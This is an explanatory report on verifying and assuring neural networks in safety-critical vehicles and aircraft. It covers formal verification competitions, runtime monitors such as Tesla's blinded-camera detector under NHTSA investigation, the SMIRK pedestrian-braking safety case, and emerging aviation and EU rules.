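Verifiers have become much faster since Reluplex. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 pairs of an ACAS Xu network and a property, within a limit of 116 seconds per pair. They proved 139 and found violations in 47. These pairs included the five that Reluplex could not finish. One of the three tools, α,β-CROWN, won the 2026 competition. It had also won in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Another, Vibecheck, came second in 2026 with no rejected answers. Bak and a colleague had built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

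The table gives the best result in 2026 on four of the competition's tasks.

| Task | Inputs that can vary | Weights per network | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts, from sensor readings | 400 to 800 | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 of 62 |
| Distance to a vehicle in computer-generated images | 5 | 0.5 to 68 million | 20 of 21 |
| Local robustness on small photographs, 100 classes | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |

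The last row understates what the tools can do, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this task, left out the photographs that a simpler method can verify. Still, the number of weights is clearly not the only obstacle. A verifier can divide the whole range of five inputs into small boxes and check each one separately, even if the network is large, but thousands of inputs would require far too many boxes.

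Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One of six image networks that Ladner and colleagues report training this way classified 85.4 per cent of small photographs in ten classes correctly, while Coakley and Gundersen's ordinary network averaged 93.6 per cent on such photographs. α,β-CROWN proved the easier-to-verify network robust on 60.3 per cent of the photographs when each colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. It reached no result for another 14 per cent within 1,000 seconds.

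Foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind chatbots and many new driving systems, cannot yet be formally verified. Most are transformers, whose calculations are harder to bound than those of ReLU units. To include transformers in the competition, the α,β-CROWN team had to shrink them to two or three layers and about 70,000 weights, which left them about 60 per cent accurate. The driving model that Song and colleagues tested has 7 billion weights.

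*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt to certify that GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights, predicts the same next word after tiny changes to the numbers that represent a text. The method multiplies an error estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 2, sampling found no false certificates in 150 cases. At one size of change, only about 40 per cent of the texts received a certificate. Checking a safety factor by sampling also provides weaker evidence than a proof, and each certificate applies to only one text.

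### Why nobody can specify a pedestrian

A verifier can check how ACAS Xu responds to "an intruder 1,500 feet ahead" because that condition is already a statement about the network's inputs. To prove that a network recognises every pedestrian, someone would first have to write "this image shows a pedestrian" as an exact formula about pixels, and that formula could replace the network. The same problem applies to recognising a school bus with flashing lights, and a faster verifier would not solve it.

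Researchers therefore usually prove local robustness around individual photographs. The verifier calculates the lowest possible score of the correct class and the highest possible score of every other class, and the proof succeeds if the first is greater than all the others. This rules out errors on some manipulated images, but it covers a tiny part of what a car's camera records. A pedestrian who takes one step changes many pixels by far more than 2 out of 255, so a proof for one photograph does not cover the next frame of the same video.

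A network can also be locally robust without using the right features. The chest X-ray networks could identify a hospital from a metal token in the corner of the image. Changing every pixel by less than one per cent leaves the token visible, so a network could be provably robust to such changes and still base its diagnosis on the hospital rather than on signs of disease.

Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, focus the proofs on dangerous errors. They point out that mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign is much more dangerous than mistaking it for a no-passing sign, yet ordinary robustness proofs treat the two errors alike. Their method finds the pixels that matter most for the dangerous confusion and proves that limited changes to those pixels cannot cause it. This uses computing time better, but each proof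 covers only one photograph and assumes that all other pixels stay the same.

A more ambitious approach is to describe the images indirectly. In the competition's task with computer-generated images, one network turns a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings into a picture of a vehicle ahead, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as a single network with five inputs, so all pictures of a vehicle at about a given distance can be specified as a range of numbers. But the proof covers only pictures that the first network can generate, so if that network's training data contained nobody pushing a bicycle at night, the proof does not cover that situation.

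Another task in the competition uses a detailed three-dimensional scan of rooms to calculate how an image changes when the camera moves. This needs no learned generator, but the movements are very small, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

### Verifying a small part of a large system

Engineers can also leave the large network unverified and give the final decision to a small one. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) split a robot's software this way in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*. A large model condenses the camera image and the spoken or written task into a short list of numbers. A safety module with two layers of 32 units receives this list and simple sensor readings, such as 11 lidar distances, and chooses the action.

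The property to verify might be that the module never commands the robot to drive forward when the lidar shows an obstacle close ahead. It has to hold for every possible list from the large model, so that a misinterpreted image cannot make the module break the rule. Where the verifier cannot certify the module, a separate check replaces unsafe actions while the robot is running. The robots committed no safety violations in any of the simulated environments. However, the certificate guarantees only that, with high probability, at most a small share of the certified region is unsafe.

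This approach works if simple sensors can measure the hazard. A lidar distance is enough to avoid a wall, but it does not show whether a school bus has its stop arm out. In Tempe, even a verified rule about objects in the car's lane would not have applied until about 1.5 seconds before impact, which was too late to stop within Uber's braking limits. Responding earlier would have required predicting that the woman would keep walking.

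Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose a broader division in which the perception network passes on an explicit description of the scene, including its uncertainty. They reason that safety requirements refer to objects, positions and movements rather than pixels. Engineers could verify the parts of the system that use this description, and have the system switch to a simpler, verified controller if something goes wrong.

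The Waymo recall illustrates what this could achieve. The requirement "A car that has stopped for a school bus stays stopped while the stop arm is out" is easy to state in terms of such a description. If the decision software had been small enough to verify, a search for violations might have found the rule about clearing the way before any car drove past a bus. Verification would not have prevented the violation of 12 January, when a remote agent wrongly answered "No" to the question about the bus and its signals. Given that false description, the software could have satisfied the property and still driven on.

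The description still comes from a network that nobody can fully specify. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues consider a perfect network unlikely for any real task and recommend statistical guarantees instead. Engineers would extend these guarantees from the network to the whole system. Such guarantees for recognizing school buses would again require thousands of test encounters without a miss.

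## Tesla's detector for blinded cameras

Nobody can prove that a network will recognise every pedestrian, so developers often add a runtime monitor that checks the system while it runs. Tesla's degradation detection system monitors the cameras of Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes but needs a driver to supervise it. The monitor is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and warn the driver in time to take over. NHTSA is investigating nine crashes in which it may have failed to do so.

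### A crash in low sun

Just after 5 p.m. on 27 November 2023, a two-vehicle collision closed one lane of Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona. Two people in a Toyota 4Runner stopped and got out to direct traffic, according to CTV News' *U.S. to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*. A Tesla Model Y then hit the 4Runner and one of the two people, a 71-year-old woman, who died at the scene. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* reports that the Tesla was using FSD and travelling at high speed, and that sun glare had also caused the earlier collision. Police did not charge the Tesla's driver, because the sun had been in the driver's eyes.

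FSD relies on the driver as its backup, but here low sun affected both the driver and the cameras. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cameras miss an obstacle once in 1,000 approaches and the driver misses it once in 100. If the two failures are independent, they happen together once in 100,000 approaches. If low sun causes most failures of both, they could happen together almost once in 1,000. A warning to look at the road does little for a driver who can't see it either, but an earlier warning to slow down could help.

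### Nine crashes

NHTSA opened the first stage of the investigation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), which listed four crashes and about 2.4 million vehicles. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers nine crashes and about 3.2 million vehicles. One of the nine crashes killed the woman in Arizona, and another injured someone. If NHTSA finds a safety defect and Tesla does not issue a recall, a panel would consider whether to force one, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*.

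In 2024, the alleged defect was a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. The current allegation is more specifically that the monitor fails to detect that the cameras are impaired and to warn the driver.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the investigation, reports that in the crashes reviewed, the monitor either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, in which the monitor again did not detect the problem or gave too little warning. In each of these additional crashes, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

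Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted a report on the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the updated monitor may have affected three of the nine crashes. This claim is weak, because "affected" could mean only that the warning would have come somewhat earlier, and the update apparently would not have changed the other six crashes. When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it extended its concern to the monitor "both as originally deployed and later updated" and added six more recent incidents for review. In March the agency did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

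When a warning works, the driver takes over and there is usually no crash to report, so the investigation contains mostly failures. Three out of nine is therefore not the monitor's success rate. Nine crashes could happen even with a monitor that caught 99 per cent of dangerous situations, if the cars encountered enough of them.

The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Calculating a crash rate would also require knowing how far the cars drove in poor visibility. According to MarketBeat's *Tesla Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*, Tesla said in April 2026 that its customers had driven nearly 10 billion miles with FSD, but most of those miles were presumably in clear conditions.

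### Tesla's response

Tesla maintains that drivers must pay attention and intervene when necessary, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*. This makes the monitor more important, because drivers can't easily tell what the cameras see. NHTSA writes in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026) that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they had to act.

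The letter also quotes public statements that could make drivers less cautious, including Tesla's "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and CEO Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asks Tesla whether each of 15 such examples implies more capability than the system has.

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla announced "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. NHTSA has asked Tesla for a technical description, test results and a list of the cars that use it. Better processing of the camera signal would presumably help less in dense dust or fog, which block much of the light from a vehicle ahead before it reaches the camera.

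Accounts differ on which vehicles have new cameras. Transport Topics reports that Tesla has changed the cameras on older vehicles to address the problem. In MarketBeat's summary of the same call, Musk said that Tesla had changed the cameras some months earlier and that NHTSA's filings referred to older vehicles. This could mean that only newer cars have the new cameras. Tesla also said that its software now restricts FSD when a build-up of residue blocks the view. Residue collects slowly, but a car reaching the top of a hill can face low sun within a second.

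Outsiders cannot check how well any of this works. Tesla asked NHTSA in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) to keep its marked answers secret permanently, arguing that they would help competitors and that others could use them to damage its brand. A later answer has no public version either, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

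Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them, including the data on individual crashes, to 23 September. No public sign of a recall or an end to the investigation has appeared since then.

### How a monitor can notice trouble

The simplest monitors check the quality of the sensor data. In glare, many pixels reach their maximum value and carry no more detail. In fog, contrast fades with distance. If V is the visibility, defined as the distance at which 5 per cent of the contrast remains, then at distance d the remaining share is

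C(d) = e^(−3d/V)

When visibility is 100 metres, a car 50 metres ahead keeps 22 per cent of its contrast. A monitor can estimate visibility from objects of known appearance, such as lane markings, without recognising anything else in the scene. But average image quality can be misleading, because the sun may wash out only the small part of the image containing the stopped car.

Other monitors use the network's own confidence. A classifier usually turns its raw scores z into numbers that add up to 1:

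p(i) = e^z(i) / Σ e^z(j), summed over all classes j.

The monitor warns if the network's highest output probability, p, is below a threshold. It can miss failures because training rewards high probabilities on familiar examples but does not teach the network to give low probabilities on unfamiliar ones. For example, the network may classify a washed-out picture as an empty road with high confidence, and the monitor would then give no warning.

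The chest X-ray results of Chapagai and colleagues from Hanoi give a rough idea of how well low confidence identifies a network's errors. Flagging the less confident half of their convolutional network's diagnoses would have caught about 63 per cent of the wrong ones, along with about 33 per cent of the correct ones.

A monitor can also measure how far an input is from the training data. Comparing pixels directly would be of little use, so the monitor usually takes the list of features f that the network has calculated from the image. It compares this list with the average μ of the training images:

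D² = (f − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − μ)

The matrix S describes how the features normally vary together, so a deviation counts for more if it is unusual in the training data. A large D suggests distribution shift. But D can be small even when an image is unusable. If the training data contains thousands of pictures taken in low sun, another one will be close to them even if the sun hides a pedestrian.

Comparing sensors avoids some of these problems. If radar indicates a large object 80 metres ahead and the camera network indicates an empty road, the car can slow down before determining which is wrong. Radar works in glare, and fog and dust affect it much less than they affect cameras. Tesla removed radar from its cars when it introduced the degradation detection system in 2021, so the system could not use radar as an independent check on the cameras.

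Musk justified this by arguing that radar adds more noise than information. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes a private message in which Musk wrote that cameras alone would be safer than cameras and radar. Musk agreed that high-resolution radar would improve on cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed. Electrek, a persistent critic of Tesla on this subject, replies that it did. False radar echoes are a problem if each one makes the car brake. They matter less if radar is used only to detect that the cameras may be missing something, although the car must still respond somehow when the two disagree.

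Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us" during the first stage of the investigation. The agency considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. The contents are not public. Electrek infers from the title that Tesla's own analysis showed that radar detects hazards that cameras miss, but the title alone is weak evidence for that.

A system with only cameras can still compare successive images. A vehicle ahead does not suddenly vanish, so a monitor could raise an alarm whenever the software loses track of one without detecting that it left the lane. This might have helped in some of the crashes where FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead, but not in those where it never detected one.

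Tesla's monitor is at least partly learned. NHTSA asks about two versions, the "legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and requests the size of the training, validation and test data for each, along with the number of examples that show fog, glare or airborne dust. A learned monitor can fail for the same reasons as the network it checks, for example if its training data has plenty of fog but little dust.

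### False alarms against missed detections

Every monitor of this kind has a threshold, and lowering it catches more dangerous situations but raises more false alarms. A monitor that checks the cameras ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If 0.1 per cent of these checks give a false alarm, and each counts separately, the driver gets 36 false alarms in an hour of good visibility.

In an invented example, the monitor calculates an impairment score for each image. Scores for clear images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for impaired images have the same spread but a mean of 3 with an ordinary camera, or 5 with a better one.

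| Alarm threshold | False alarms per hour | Impaired images detected, ordinary camera | Impaired images detected, better camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 819 | 84% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 49 | 50% | 98% |
| 4 | 1.1 | 16% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 2% | 50% |

No threshold is acceptable with the ordinary camera. A threshold that allows one false alarm an hour misses five out of six impaired images. Changing the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, while a better camera or a second sensor reduces both.

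Developers can also require several alarms in a row before warning the driver. Requiring three adds only 0.2 seconds of delay, but errors in successive images are far from independent, because a picture taken a tenth of a second later shows nearly the same scene. A wet road that looks like glare in one image will probably look like glare in the next thirty. The requirement therefore turns 36 separate alarms into fewer, longer ones, but does not remove them. If errors were independent, three false alarms in a row would have a probability of 0.001³, or one in a billion, and the driver would get one about every 28,000 hours.

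Frequent false alarms can also lead drivers to ignore warnings. Suppose the cameras are dangerously impaired once in 100 hours, and the monitor gives one false warning an hour. The driver then gets about 100 false warnings for each real one and may well have stopped reacting by the time the real one comes. A similar fear of false alarms led Uber to suppress emergency braking for one second in Tempe.

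In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. It may have wanted to make false alarms less annoying, but its reasons are not public. A silent yellow message is a poor way to warn drivers who aren't watching the road, and they are the ones who most need the warning. NHTSA has asked for any studies of how the change affected drivers' ability to notice the alert and respond.

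The agency also asks for the figures needed to judge the trade-off: the threshold for both versions of the monitor, and each version's number of correct alarms, false alarms, missed detections and correct non-alarms. For every update since April 2023 that reduced false braking or slowing in poor visibility, it asks whether the change led to more missed detections. These counts would be more informative than the nine crashes because they include the occasions when the monitor worked. But they depend on Tesla's labelling, which the company has told NHTSA has limits.

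### How much warning a driver needs

A correct warning is useless if it comes too late. If the driver needs a time r to respond and then brakes at a constant deceleration a from speed v, the car travels vr + v²/2a before it stops. To stop in front of a stationary obstacle, the warning has to come at least

t = r + v/2a

before the car would otherwise reach it. US road designers usually allow 2.5 seconds for a driver to notice a hazard and start braking. A driver who has been supervising an automated system may take longer, so the table also gives the result for 5 seconds. Braking is at 7 m/s², the limit in Uber's test car.

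| Speed | Warning needed, 2.5 s response | Distance | Warning needed, 5 s response | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s (45 mph) | 3.9 s | 79 m | 6.4 s | 129 m |
| 30 m/s (67 mph) | 4.6 s | 139 m | 7.1 s | 214 m |
| 35 m/s (78 mph) | 5.0 s | 175 m | 7.5 s | 263 m |

An alert "immediately before" a crash, as NHTSA describes it, comes far too late for the driver to stop at any of these speeds. Steering around the obstacle can take less distance than stopping, but it requires a free lane that the driver can see.

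The July letter divides the warning into stages. For each condition in which FSD gives control back to the driver, NHTSA asks for the time

- from the moment the glare, fog or dust comes into view until the system recognises it;
- from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or to disengage;
- from first detection until the driver gets an alert;
- from the alert until the system disengages.

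The agency also asks whether the car brakes, slows or steers as it hands over control and, for each crash, how much time passed between the last visibility alert and the impact. The agency counts a crash if FSD was active at any point in the 15 seconds beforehand, so a crash still counts if the system switches itself off at the last moment.

If recognising the glare takes 1 second and issuing the alert takes another 0.5 seconds, a driver travelling at 30 m/s with a 2.5-second response needs the monitor to start processing the glare 6.1 seconds, or 184 metres, before the obstacle.

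In fog, an alert about a stopped car may never come early enough. With a visibility of 100 metres, the stopped car becomes visible at most 100 metres ahead, but a driver at 30 m/s needs 139 metres to stop. The monitor has to react to the fog itself, and the approaching car has to slow to about 24 m/s (53 mph) before any obstacle appears. NHTSA therefore also asks how far FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

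### Handing control to a simpler system

A monitor can work without a person. In the Simplex design, which engineers at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s, a complex controller runs the system most of the time while a simpler one stands by. A decision module switches to the simple controller if the complex one is about to take the system beyond the situations from which the simple one can recover. Engineers can then focus their proofs on the simple controller and the decision module, so the complex controller can be a neural network that nobody can verify.

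For a car, the simple controller might only keep the lane and brake. If it takes 0.5 seconds to respond, the car needs 30 × 0.5 + 30²/14 ≈ 79 metres to stop from 30 m/s, compared with 139 metres for the driver in the table. The module must therefore switch to this controller before the nearest obstacle is less than 79 metres away.

This rule is unreliable when the cameras are blinded, because the module may not detect an obstacle. A more cautious rule treats the road as blocked beyond the distance over which the sensors can confirm that it is empty. In glare that distance shrinks and the car slows down, whether or not anything is there. With the cautious rule, however, false alarms cause braking, which can lead to a collision from behind. Stopping in a motorway lane is also dangerous, so the simple controller needs somewhere safe to take the car and enough working sensors to get there.

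In FSD, the driver acts as the simple controller. Nobody can verify a driver, and a driver's response time varies from moment to moment. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its data on drivers' reaction times and its assessment of how the activities it allows behind the wheel affect drivers' ability to intervene.

### Clear images and familiar mistakes

A perfect detector of glare, fog and dust would not have caught most of the other failures described so far. In Tempe the software mispredicted the woman's path, and on East Oltorf Street a remote agent gave the Waymo car a wrong answer, although both systems had the data they needed. To catch such errors, a monitor has to check how the system interprets the images. It could use rules, for example that any object moving towards the car's lane is a hazard whatever its class, but someone would have to think of each rule in advance.

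Shortcuts are even harder to detect, because they work best on data that a monitor classifies as normal. An X-ray from a hospital in the training set is sharp and similar to the training images, and the network's confidence may be very high. The image will pass all of these checks even if that confidence comes from the metal token in the corner. A second network trained on the same images would probably make the same prediction, since it could have learned the same shortcut. The monitor might raise an alarm when the network is moved to a new hospital with different scanners, but it would not raise one when the network misses pneumonia in a patient at the old hospital because the X-ray came from a ward where few patients have it.

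## A pedestrian braking system with a published safety case

Monitors miss shortcuts that work on familiar data, so developers have to find these shortcuts before release. Development traceability, the recorded links from safety requirements to data, model and tests, is meant to help. Companies rarely publish these links. SMIRK, a research system that brakes for pedestrians, is one of the few complete public examples. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson et al., 2022) describes how a Swedish project of research institutes and companies built it over two years. The project released the code, 185 GB of image data and the whole safety case.

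SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers stress that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle.

### What SMIRK does

The operational design domain is a single-lane asphalt road through open green fields, in clear weather with the sun overhead. The car drives at up to 70 km/h with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. Borg and colleagues chose such easy conditions so that they could finish the safety case, which still contains 34 items of evidence and argument.

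Radar detects objects ahead, and the software calculates how soon the car would hit them. If a collision is less than 4 seconds away, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image. If it finds one, a monitor checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules check that the result is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not in midair. The car brakes only if the detection passes these checks, and always at full force.

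The hazard analysis identified two ways SMIRK could kill someone. It could miss a pedestrian, although the driver might still brake in time. It could also brake for something that is not a pedestrian. The developers call this ghost braking, and the driver could do nothing about it.

### One requirement from hazard to claim

The table follows the hazard of a missed pedestrian through the published records.

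| Link | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | SMIRK misses a pedestrian and does not brake |
| System requirement | Brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| Requirement for the recognition component | Identify the pedestrian whenever the radar predicts a collision within 4 seconds |
| Performance target | Miss at most 7% within 50 metres |
| Data requirement | Include every type of pedestrian found in the operational design domain |
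| Data | Eight simulated figures with 616 runs each: three figures for training, two for the developers' own tests, three for independent verification |
| Trained model | YOLOv5s, a standard object detector with about 7.5 million weights, trained for 10 passes through the data |
| Verification result | 0.18% missed by the network alone, 3.2% with the monitor |
| Claim in the safety case | The recognition component meets its safety requirements within the operational design domain |

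The data requirement is easy to misread, because only the three datasets together include every type of pedestrian. The training data contained two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, but no children or construction workers. The developers deliberately used different figures for training and testing, because a test on unfamiliar figures shows whether the network has learned more than the appearance of the familiar ones.

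The verification result is based on 92,592 images, but these show only three figures on the same kind of road, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests.

The developers also tested the whole system in 25 scenarios, chosen from 2,430 combinations of figure, distance, direction and speed to cover every pair of conditions at least once. SMIRK started braking at the first possible moment in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car.

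### The monitor and the construction worker

SMIRK's monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers and then tries to rebuild it. It learns to do this well for images like those in its training data. If x is the original image, x′ the rebuilt one and n the number of values in each, the error is

E = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The monitor rejects the detection if E is above 0.004. The car then does not brake, and the driver remains in control. The developers switched the monitor off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it could not reliably distinguish pedestrians from other shapes.

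SMIRK met its limit on false detections, 0.1 per cent of images within 80 metres, only with the monitor. On the verification data, the network alone had a false detection rate of 0.21 per cent. The monitor reduced this to 0.015 per cent and rejected every cube and pyramid in the test.

It also rejected real pedestrians. The number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927. The counts for each figure at all distances show where most of the increase came from.

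| Figure in the verification data | Images | Missed by the network alone | Missed with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 67,569 | 74 | 87 |
| Construction worker | 67,609 | 54 | 2,600 |
| Child | 67,534 | 4,126 | 4,329 |

Most of the misses for the child occurred at more than 80 metres, outside the range that the requirements cover. The misses for the construction worker are more serious. The monitor caused 2,546 additional misses, all within 50 metres. Each of the three figures appears in about 29,000 images at that range, so SMIRK missed the construction worker in almost 9 per cent of them, which is above the limit of 7 per cent. The average over all three figures is 3.2 per cent, so it does not show this failure.

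This is probably because the construction worker looks unlike the three people in the training data. SMIRK must reject inputs that do not resemble the training data, and it must also identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. These requirements conflict when a pedestrian looks unfamiliar. The project's table of links would not show the conflict, because it connects each requirement to data but not to other requirements.

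The records are also inconsistent about how often SMIRK may fail. A written requirement states that in 99 per cent of five-image sequences, SMIRK must detect the pedestrian in at least four images. The test protocol instead allowed 3 per cent of sequences to fail. With the monitor on, 2.3 per cent failed, so SMIRK passed the test without meeting the requirement as written. Engineers who had not helped to develop the network verified it and concluded that it met all requirements.

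### Why nobody can trace a weight

In conventional software, engineers break a broad requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can code each one without further information. A comment above each function names the requirement it implements. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) explains that engineers check these links in both directions because a requirement with no matching code suggests that someone forgot to implement it, and code that traces to no requirement may do something nobody wanted.

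A neural network breaks this chain. Nobody can point to the weights in SMIRK that keep the share of missed pedestrians below 7 per cent, because the same weights also help reject cones and locate the pedestrian in the image. Software could calculate which training images most influenced a particular weight, but a reviewer would learn little, since nobody can interpret the role of a single weight.

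Aravantinos and Diehl attribute the problem to the task as much as to the network, because nobody can specify precisely how to recognise a pedestrian.

They propose replacing the precise requirements with everything the training software needs to produce the weights: the training data, the network's architecture and a learning configuration, which includes the loss function, hyperparameters, random seed and software and hardware versions. This links each set of weights to the exact version of its training data, which developers otherwise easily lose track of.

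Linking the data to a requirement takes an additional document, the proposed domain coverage model. Suppose a system must recognise obstacles in cities. Every image in the dataset shows a city, so linking the whole dataset to this requirement would not justify any particular image. The domain coverage model divides "city" into situations such as roundabouts and one-way streets, and each image belongs to one of them. If a situation has very many images, the division is probably too coarse. If it has hardly any, the division may be too fine, or the data may have a gap.

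SMIRK's simulated runs are a simple model of this kind, with far fewer variables than a real city. Each figure crosses the road in 560 runs, which combine four speeds, seven angles, ten distances and two directions, and moves along the road in another 56.

Aravantinos and Diehl also want developers to record their trial and error by linking each version of the network to the previous one and to the score that justified the change. The score should reflect safety, for example by penalising the network more for mistaking a pedestrian for a car than for the reverse. This record would show how many attempts preceded the final model, but developers could cheat by presenting their last attempt as their first. A rule could prevent this by making them start from an approved list of simple networks and change one thing at a time, though some networks improve only after several changes together. Even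 an honest record can mislead, since retraining with a different seed may raise the score by chance.

The safety conference SAFECOMP rejected the paper in 2019, and the published version includes the reviews. One reviewer objected that the domain coverage model gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its requirements. The objection is correct, because good coverage allows a network to learn the right behaviour but does not ensure that it does.

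### From links to an argument

The method behind SMIRK's safety case accepts this limit. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York write that data alone cannot guarantee that a model will meet its safety requirements. AMLAS therefore combines evidence from six stages:

- Scoping: engineers decide which system hazards the learned component can contribute to.
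- Requirements: they translate these into measurable targets.
- Data: they specify and check the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of the data.
- Learning: developers train and compare models, and record the reasons for their choices in a log.
- Verification: other people test the chosen model on data that the developers have not seen.
- Deployment: engineers test the model inside the complete system and plan for its known errors.

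Each stage ends with an argument that links a claim to evidence. In SMIRK's verification argument, the main claim is that the model meets its requirements. It rests on three supporting claims: that the testers were independent, that the verification data was suitable and that the simulator represented the conditions of use. An assessor can challenge each of these separately. They could question the last, for example, because all the basic shapes gave the same simplified radar signal, a limitation that Borg and colleagues acknowledge.

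AMLAS covers only the learned component, and it assumes the hazard analysis for the whole system is correct. It might have helped with the classifier in Uber's test car, but not with the hand-written rule that discarded a pedestrian's history.

*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) says that the safety requirements in AMLAS are always based on performance and robustness. AMLAS does make these two mandatory, but it also allows others, such as interpretability, when they affect safety. Developers can therefore add a requirement about which features a network may rely on, but they are not required to.

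### What the rules demand in late 2026

In a 2026 paper on its approach to AI, the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) writes that learned behaviour may be difficult to describe fully through ordinary traceability, in which requirements are passed down from the system to its parts. Its alternative is learning assurance, which consists of planned checks on the data, the training process and the trained model. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen et al., 2026) describes AI assurance as one of four building blocks in EASA's approach, which also requires an operational design domain for the machine-learning part itself.

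On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*). In September 2026 the agency was still moving towards such requirements (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026).

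The aviation industry's own standard for developing aircraft systems that contain machine learning, and getting them certified, is late. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, formed a joint committee in 2019 to produce it, under the name ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. The committee's slides for a US regulator, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target publication date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026, and supporting documents, including one on use cases, as due in June 2027.

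The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 for cars in December 2024. Following it involves setting safety requirements for AI components, controlling the data, and arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable. It is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard, and is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

The EU AI Act requires both kinds of traceability for systems it classifies as high-risk. Providers must document the design, data and tests, which is development traceability. The systems must also log events automatically while in use, which supports decision traceability. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says amendments have postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. For high-risk AI built into products, the date is 2 August 2028,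 according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The Act applies to cars and aircraft mostly indirectly, through rules under the EU's vehicle and aviation laws. EASA's specifications are part of this process.

| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's AI specifications | Proposed in November 2025, with domain-specific requirements to follow | Evidence about data, training and the trained model |
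| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | A documented process for development and certification |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published, voluntary | A safety argument for AI in road vehicles |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | In force, but these duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Technical documentation and automatic logs |

A log from SMIRK could show that the network detected the construction worker and that the monitor then rejected the detection. The development records show that the training data included no construction worker, which is a plausible explanation for the rejection.

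### Complete records and wrong causes

A developer can keep every record these rules require while the network relies on a wrong cause. In the chest X-ray experiments, adding a second hospital's images to the training data raised the pooled score largely because the network could tell the hospitals apart. This change would appear as a justified improvement in a trial-and-error record of the kind Aravantinos and Diehl propose.

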